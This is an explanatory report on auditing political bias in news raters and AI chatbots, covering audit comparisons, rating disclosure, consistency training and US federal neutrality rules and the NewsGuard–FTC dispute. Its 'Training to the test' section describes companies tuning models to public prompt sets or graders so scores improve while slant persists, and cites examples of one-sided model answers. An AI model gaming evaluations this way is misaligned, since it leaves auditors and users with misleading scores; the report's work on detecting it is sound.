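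*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) suggests replacing the scale with a list of the specific ways in which a sentence can be biased. It cites research in which showing readers an article's left-right position discouraged them from reading opposing views, although it was meant to encourage them. However, Dutta and colleagues found that their eight features together explained 73% of the variation in the single score, so the score summarises them fairly well.

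### A measure that failed when moved

Before language models, researchers often measured a newspaper's slant by counting party phrases. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro developed the method in 2010. They found phrases that one party's members of Congress used much more often than the other's, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. They then counted these phrases in each newspaper to see which party's members its language more closely resembled.

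Dutta and colleagues tested a version of this method on television. They took congressional speeches from 2015 and 2016 and selected the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases that also appeared regularly in news transcripts. They then trained a statistical model to predict each member of Congress's position on a left-right scale derived from votes, based on how often the member used these phrases. Its predictions for members excluded from the training data correlated at 0.85 with their actual positions.

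When they applied the same model to 250 television segments that three trained research assistants had scored by hand, the correlation fell to 0.225. The model accounted for about 68% of the variation among politicians, which on its own would have been good reason to trust it, but only 5% of the variation in the television scores.

Part of the problem is that presenters talk differently from senators. A presenter who repeats a Republican phrase to mock it still counts as using it. A segment is also only about 800 words, so it may contain few of the phrases. The original study used whole newspapers, and even then the correlation between the scores and the papers' reported ideology was 0.40.

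Counting words can work. A different method, which compares the words in a cable segment with those used on ABC, CBS and NBC, reached a correlation of 0.82 on 224 of the segments. GPT-4o reached 0.92 on all 250. The researchers chose segments from across the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get than in a random sample with many neutral segments.

Dutta and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's scores depended on having seen the programmes in its training data. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.92 for segments broadcast before its training data ended and 0.94 for later ones, so they probably didn't depend on memorised transcripts. GPT-4o could still have identified a station or presenter from the text. Four other models with different reported leanings reproduced the main findings, including that Fox News was further from neutral than MSNBC.

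The researcher David Rozado compared how often language models use phrases typical of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and found the models' wording closer to the Democrats'. That fits other evidence, but applying the method to chatbots could distort the results, just as applying it to television did. A chatbot might write "undocumented immigrants" because most newspapers do, even in an essay in favour of deporting them. Before relying on phrase counts, an auditor should have a balanced panel score a few hundred chatbot answers and check whether the counts predict the panel's scores.

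### Comparing the model audits

The audits of language models can be compared in the same way as the news raters. The table shows what six of them found for the four best-known families of models:

| Audit | Measure | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, second round | Slant people perceived | Left | Left | Not noticeable | Furthest left |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Even-handed pairs | 89% | 94% to 95% | 97% | 96% |
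| NewsBench, May 2026 | Direction of neutrality failures | Left, 16 to 1 | Left, 13 to 1 | Left, 5 to 1 | Right, 4 to 1 |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Left-only and right-only answers | 80% and 3% | 43% and 0% | 7% and 0% | 40% and 33% |
| Stray and colleagues, 2026 | Liberal side's approval minus conservative side's | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Convovo, autumn 2026 | Party chosen, when it chose one | 97% Democratic | Not tested | Not tested | 92% Republican |

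Grok is the furthest left of the major models in the first audit, nearly the most even-handed in the second and right-leaning in the third. In the Post's test, it gave slightly more left-only answers than right-only ones. Claude passes about 95% of pairs in its maker's test but gives only the left's case in more than 40% of its answers to the Post. Even Gemini, which looks close to neutral in most rows, had mostly left-leaning failures in NewsBench.

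#### Why they disagree

Differences between model versions explain some of this. More than a year separates the Grok that people saw as furthest left from the Grok 4.7 that picked Republicans, and its maker may have changed it a good deal in between. But versions can't be the whole explanation, because NewsBench came out only a month before the Post's test, and their results still differed on which way Grok usually leans.

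The questions and settings matter at least as much. In the rerun of the Post's test, removing the system prompt and the fringe questions cut Claude's share of left-only answers from 38% to zero, with the same model and definition of slant.

The two tests also define slant differently. Grok could write equally good essays for two candidates, as Anthropic's test requires, and still pick the Republican every time in Convovo's test.

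The choice of grader seems to matter less for these four families, although it mattered a lot for Llama 4 in Anthropic's test. The automated grader in the rerun matched nearly all of the Post's labels, so the change of grader can't explain the fall in Claude's left-only answers. NewsBench's scores are less certain because its AI judges agreed less closely with the experts.

Auditors can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Two versions of Grok answering two sets of questions would produce four sets of answers. If two graders scored each set of answers under two definitions of slant, the auditor would have 16 scores. Suppose the eight scores for one set of questions average 20 points to the left, and the eight for the other average 5 points to the right. Changing the questions would have moved the average score by 25 points. The auditor could work out the effects of the version,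 definition and grader in the same way.

#### What holds up

Gemini scored closer to balance than OpenAI's models in all five audits that tested both. If each result were a coin toss, all five would agree about one time in 16, which isn't very rare. But some of the gaps, including the one in the Post's test, are far too large to be due to chance. The audits also used different questions and graders, except that the Post took its questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, so those two audits are not fully independent.

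OpenAI's models and Claude also lean left in all of these audits that included them and measured direction. Members of the public, a newspaper reporter and AI judges tuned to a bipartisan group of experts all found this, as did many Democrats in the survey. The leftward lean therefore seems well established for American political questions, but it may not hold elsewhere, since the Swedish study put five of its six models near the middle of Swedish politics.

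The size of the lean was not consistent across tests. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers was 80% in the Post's test and 16% in the last stage of the rerun. Grok's position was not consistent either, so a headline that calls it simply right-wing or left-wing is based on only one row of the table.

#### Predicting what users see

An audit should also predict how the chatbot behaves in ordinary use. When volunteers asked their own ChatGPT accounts for voting advice before the midterms, it almost never recommended a candidate outright. From Convovo's forced-choice result alone, one might have expected it to tell nearly all of them to vote Democratic. The forced choice may have revealed a real preference, but it predicted very poorly how often users would encounter it.

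The same experiment found a small shift towards the user's own party when ChatGPT's memory was on, which none of the six audits was designed to detect. An auditor could test for this by scoring the model on a standard prompt set, writing down what that score implies for left-leaning and right-leaning users, and then checking the prediction against answers from volunteers' own accounts.

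## Publishing, updating and defending the ratings

An outlet or AI company that disputes its score needs to know how the rater reached it. The four news raters differ a good deal in how much they disclose.

### What the raters disclose

NewsGuard publishes a written report, called a Nutrition Label, with each score. The report gives NewsGuard's reasons and evidence for each of the nine criteria, any comments from the publisher, and the site's rating history. If a site seems to fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment before it publishes the rating. For example, a publisher accused of never correcting its mistakes can send a link to its corrections, and NewsGuard then decides whether the reply changes the score.

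Media Bias/Fact Check also publishes its reasons and says it corrects factual errors when someone sends credible evidence. Its primary editor has the final say, which the site says keeps ratings consistent. That may well be true, but a publisher who thinks the editor has misjudged its politics has nobody else at the site to appeal to.

AllSides normally averages an outlet's reviews. It sometimes adjusts the result, for example when one review is much more recent than the others, and promises to document every adjustment. Readers have to ask for the full table of weights for older reviews.

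Ad Fontes lets a publisher see which articles hurt its rating, but the publisher can't work out by how much because Otero and colleagues treat the weights as proprietary.

### What a model auditor should publish

Model auditors should publish every prompt and every answer, including refusals, along with the exact model version, the test dates, the system prompt and other settings, and the full instructions to any automated grader. Without the system prompt, nobody could have discovered how much the Post's instructions affected its results. The answers are just as important, because a model may never produce the same ones again.

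The company also deserves a right of reply. An auditor can send it the prompts, settings and answers a week or two before publication and print its response beside the score. If the company says it can't reproduce the results, as Google and OpenAI did with the Post's, others can use the same material to try themselves.

If auditors give an AI company notice before publishing, the company might adjust its model's answers to the specific questions in the audit. News raters don't face this risk, because a publisher can't rewrite last month's newspaper. Auditors should therefore finish testing before they contact the company, and state which version they tested even if a corrected one is available by publication day.

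### When a rating expires

AllSides gives a review full weight for seven months. The weight then falls to 55% at 15 months and 10% at 24 months. Suppose an outlet scored −5 in a review 15 months ago and −2 in one last week. The weighted average is (0.55 × −5 + 1 × −2) / 1.55, or −3.06, which is a Left rating.

If the weights fall steadily between the published figures, then nine months later the older review has a weight of 10% and the newer one about 89%. The average is then −2.30, or Lean Left. If AllSides recalculated the rating, the label would change even though nobody had reviewed the outlet again.

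These weights only set how much each review counts relative to the others, so they never make a rating expire. An outlet with a single review keeps the score from that review until AllSides reviews it again.

Ad Fontes is phasing out article scores that are more than five years old. It updates its ratings of popular outlets more often than those of obscure ones, so the age of the evidence varies. Media Bias/Fact Check ignores failed fact checks older than five years. It has used its current formula only for outlets reviewed since January 2025, so its database mixes scores from two methods.

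All of these periods are too long for a language model. The Post tested GPT-5.5 in June 2026, and by the autumn Convovo was testing GPT-6.1 Sol. Under AllSides' weights, the June result would still have counted in full towards a December rating for "ChatGPT".

Auditors should attach each score to one version of a model and mark the score as expired when the company replaces that version. They shouldn't average it with the next version's score, because the two versions may behave differently. Expired scores are worth keeping online, since they show how a company's models have changed.

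A company can also change a model's system prompt or filters without changing its name. To detect this, an auditor can repeat 50 of the questions every two weeks. Suppose 12 answers change category, ten towards the left and two towards the right. If the changes were random, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the auditor should suspend the score and repeat the whole audit. At that rate, 26 checks a year would produce about one false alarm, which is tolerable.

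### Training to the test

Some publishers have changed their practices to earn more points from NewsGuard, as NewsGuard intended. A site that starts disclosing its owners and funding and labelling its advertisements gains 15 points and gives its readers useful information. NewsGuard tries to prevent changes made only for show. For example, a site fails the corrections criterion if it corrects errors only because NewsGuard's review found them.

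AI companies can raise a model's score by training it on a public prompt set, such as Anthropic's paired prompts, or by rewarding answers that an automated grader scores highly. But a model that learns to treat both sides equally on the test's 150 topics may still favor one side on others.

#### An experiment in consistency training

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes an attempt to train away covert political bias, its term for unequal treatment that is hard to notice in a single answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity under ten headings, from sexual abuse in churches to hostility to science. When given the same request about Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

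Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, built a test from 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. A model writes both for and against each subject. An automated grader then compares the two answers in each pair and checks for 38 techniques, such as applying more scepticism to one side, to produce a score for sentiment consistency. A second score, helpfulness consistency, measures how fully each answer does what the user asked.

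The test needs both scores because a model can do well on either one and still give bad answers. It can treat the sides equally by hedging every answer, which helps nobody, or it can be helpful by eagerly adopting the view in every prompt, which fills its answers with one-sided rhetoric. According to the paper, training for only one score pushes a model towards one of these faults.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with about 500 prompts for each goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the model's answers, and the training made the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. For the balance prompts, the researchers multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, so a perfectly balanced but useless answer scored zero.

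The trained model beat every leading model in the comparison. The last column gives its results on Anthropic's paired prompts, which weren't part of the training:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
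| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The model probably learned more than how to score well with one grader. GPT-5.5, which did not grade the training answers, graded the final test, and other graders ranked the models in the same order. The improvement also carried over to Anthropic's prompts, which are worded quite differently. But Anthropic's test measures something close to helpfulness consistency, so the training should carry over to it fairly easily.

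The method also uses no human ratings of political slant. Gemini wrote the reference texts that defined the centre during training, so the model would have learned any slant in them. A balanced panel should rate the trained model's answers before anyone calls it neutral.

Some kinds of slant may have remained after the training, which targeted unequal treatment. The paper reports that the model's own policy preferences became more centrist but stayed within the same range as before, so an auditor who asked for recommendations might still find a lean. The researchers also tested only single exchanges, so they wouldn't have noticed if the model became less helpful to users who had mentioned their politics earlier in a conversation.

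Changing a model's instructions was less successful. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much. Auditors who measured only sentiment consistency would have seen an improvement.

#### Keeping some prompts secret

Auditors can check whether a model was trained to the test by keeping some of their prompts secret. Suppose a model passes 95% of 400 public prompt pairs and 88% of 400 secret ones. The 7-point gap is more than three times its standard error of about 2 points. The secret pairs might be harder, so the auditor should also run both sets on a model released before the public prompts appeared. If that model does equally well on both, the newer one was probably trained on the public set or something very like it.

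Secrecy makes an audit harder to criticise. The critic who repeated the Post's test could identify 11 fringe questions because the list was public. If the list had been secret, readers would have had to trust the Post's choice of questions, much as they have to trust Ad Fontes's weights.

Auditors can reduce this problem by showing the secret prompts to outside reviewers from the left, centre and right, and by publishing each batch once they stop using it. They can also publish beforehand a cryptographic hash of the list, which is a short code computed from the text. Readers can later use it to check whether anyone altered a question.

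Secret prompts are hard to reuse because the auditor usually has to send them to the company's servers, and the company could keep them and train on them. Each audit therefore needs some new prompts, which adds to its cost.

### Who pays for the rating

News raters often earn money from organisations with an interest in the scores. For example, Newsweek pays AllSides, and AI companies pay NewsGuard. Ad Fontes says some news organisations have asked it to audit their content. Raters should disclose such arrangements beside the ratings they could affect.

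A laboratory that grades its own model has a more direct conflict of interest. It can choose the questions and the grader, and it can withhold a bad result. An outside auditor can more easily resist pressure to report a good result if its fee doesn't depend on the result and the laboratory can't block publication.

### The federal neutrality rules

The US government is a large customer for language models and may also judge their politics. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

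In December, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to write both of the order's principles into new contracts, and gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should also change existing contracts "to the extent practicable", before extending them at the latest. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

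Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use rules, a document describing the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for items such as the system prompt and the methods and results of any bias tests. Vought sets no minimum score and requires no particular test.

The government argues that public money should buy reliable models without "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". A customer can reasonably ask for that. But the rule on partisan judgements is hard to enforce with an audit because it depends on the developer's intention. An auditor can show that a model leans left, but can't tell from its answers alone whether the developer intended it to.

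In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the goal but thinks the guidance is too weak. Vendors test their own models and can tune them to well-known benchmarks, and the main AI companies already had contracts when the guidance came out. Hickok would require independent evaluations and suspend vendors that don't comply. She also accuses the administration of applying its principles selectively. Her organisation and others warned the budget office that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but agencies kept using it.

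Hickok objects that users' reports of bad answers go to the vendor instead of the government. Her objection is only partly fair, because the guidance also tells agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations, though it offers no such process to members of the public.

The rules are now part of routine purchasing. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying them to its contracts. The budget office's guidance expires on December 11, 2027 unless its director decides otherwise.

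The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, may extend federal oversight of AI beyond government purchases. In July 2026 it asked for public comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. Masnick (2026), in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, calls the plan unconstitutional and argues that it would let the FTC punish companies for answers the administration dislikes. The FTC says the plan is about objectivity and accuracy.

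### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard's dispute with the FTC is about the use of its ratings in advertising. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chairman two months later, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. In May 2025, the FTC demanded records going back to 2018, including NewsGuard's methods, customers and finances. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the commission in January 2026 to withdraw the demand, and sued the following month.

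The FTC also restricted some of NewsGuard's potential customers. When it allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy a rival, it barred the merged company from agreements that steer advertising according to political or ideological viewpoints. After comments from Newsmax and others, the FTC defined those viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". In April 2026, three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar terms in a settlement. They can still steer advertising this way if an advertiser explicitly asks them to.

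#### The FTC's case

In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson says the commission is investigating whether advertisers and agencies broke competition law by agreeing to use shared lists of unsuitable sites to withhold advertising. The demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 outstanding in the investigation, which also covers agencies, trade associations and other raters. Ferguson adds that FTC staff narrowed the demand, that NewsGuard faced no fine, and that it hadn't shown any change in what it publishes. The Omnicom terms apply to all companies of this kind and don't name NewsGuard.

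#### NewsGuard's case

NewsGuard says the government is punishing it for journalism that the First Amendment protects. It points to Ferguson's remarks and argues that its ratings don't disfavour conservatives. By January 2026, its legal costs from the demand exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. It also says the Omnicom terms effectively stop a major customer from buying its ratings. According to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026), NewsGuard argued in its appeal that this financial burden restricts its speech.

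NewsGuard can also cite the similar case of Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. A federal court blocked the FTC's investigation of Media Matters, and an appeals court kept the block in place in October 2025 (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). Ferguson replies that Media Matters could name a specific article that it said had provoked the investigation, whereas NewsGuard names none.

#### Where the dispute stands

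Competing advertisers that agree to boycott a site may break the law even if the site's low rating is accurate, so the FTC has a legitimate question to investigate. Ferguson argues that the Omnicom merger made collusion easier and that the FTC's settlement terms prevent it. The terms are harder to defend than the investigation because they also restrict an agency that acts alone, and they cover judgements about accuracy as well as politics. An agency that wanted to keep its clients' advertisements off sites with invented stories would need each client to request it.

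On April 16, 2026, the FTC dropped its demand for records, saying the new settlement had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had widened the retaliation. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to issue a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, though NewsGuard may apply again.

NewsGuard appealed, and the appeals court in Washington heard the case on October 6, 2026. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's lawyer as arguing that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones". The judges asked him what harm the FTC's actions had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court had not ruled when these reports were published.
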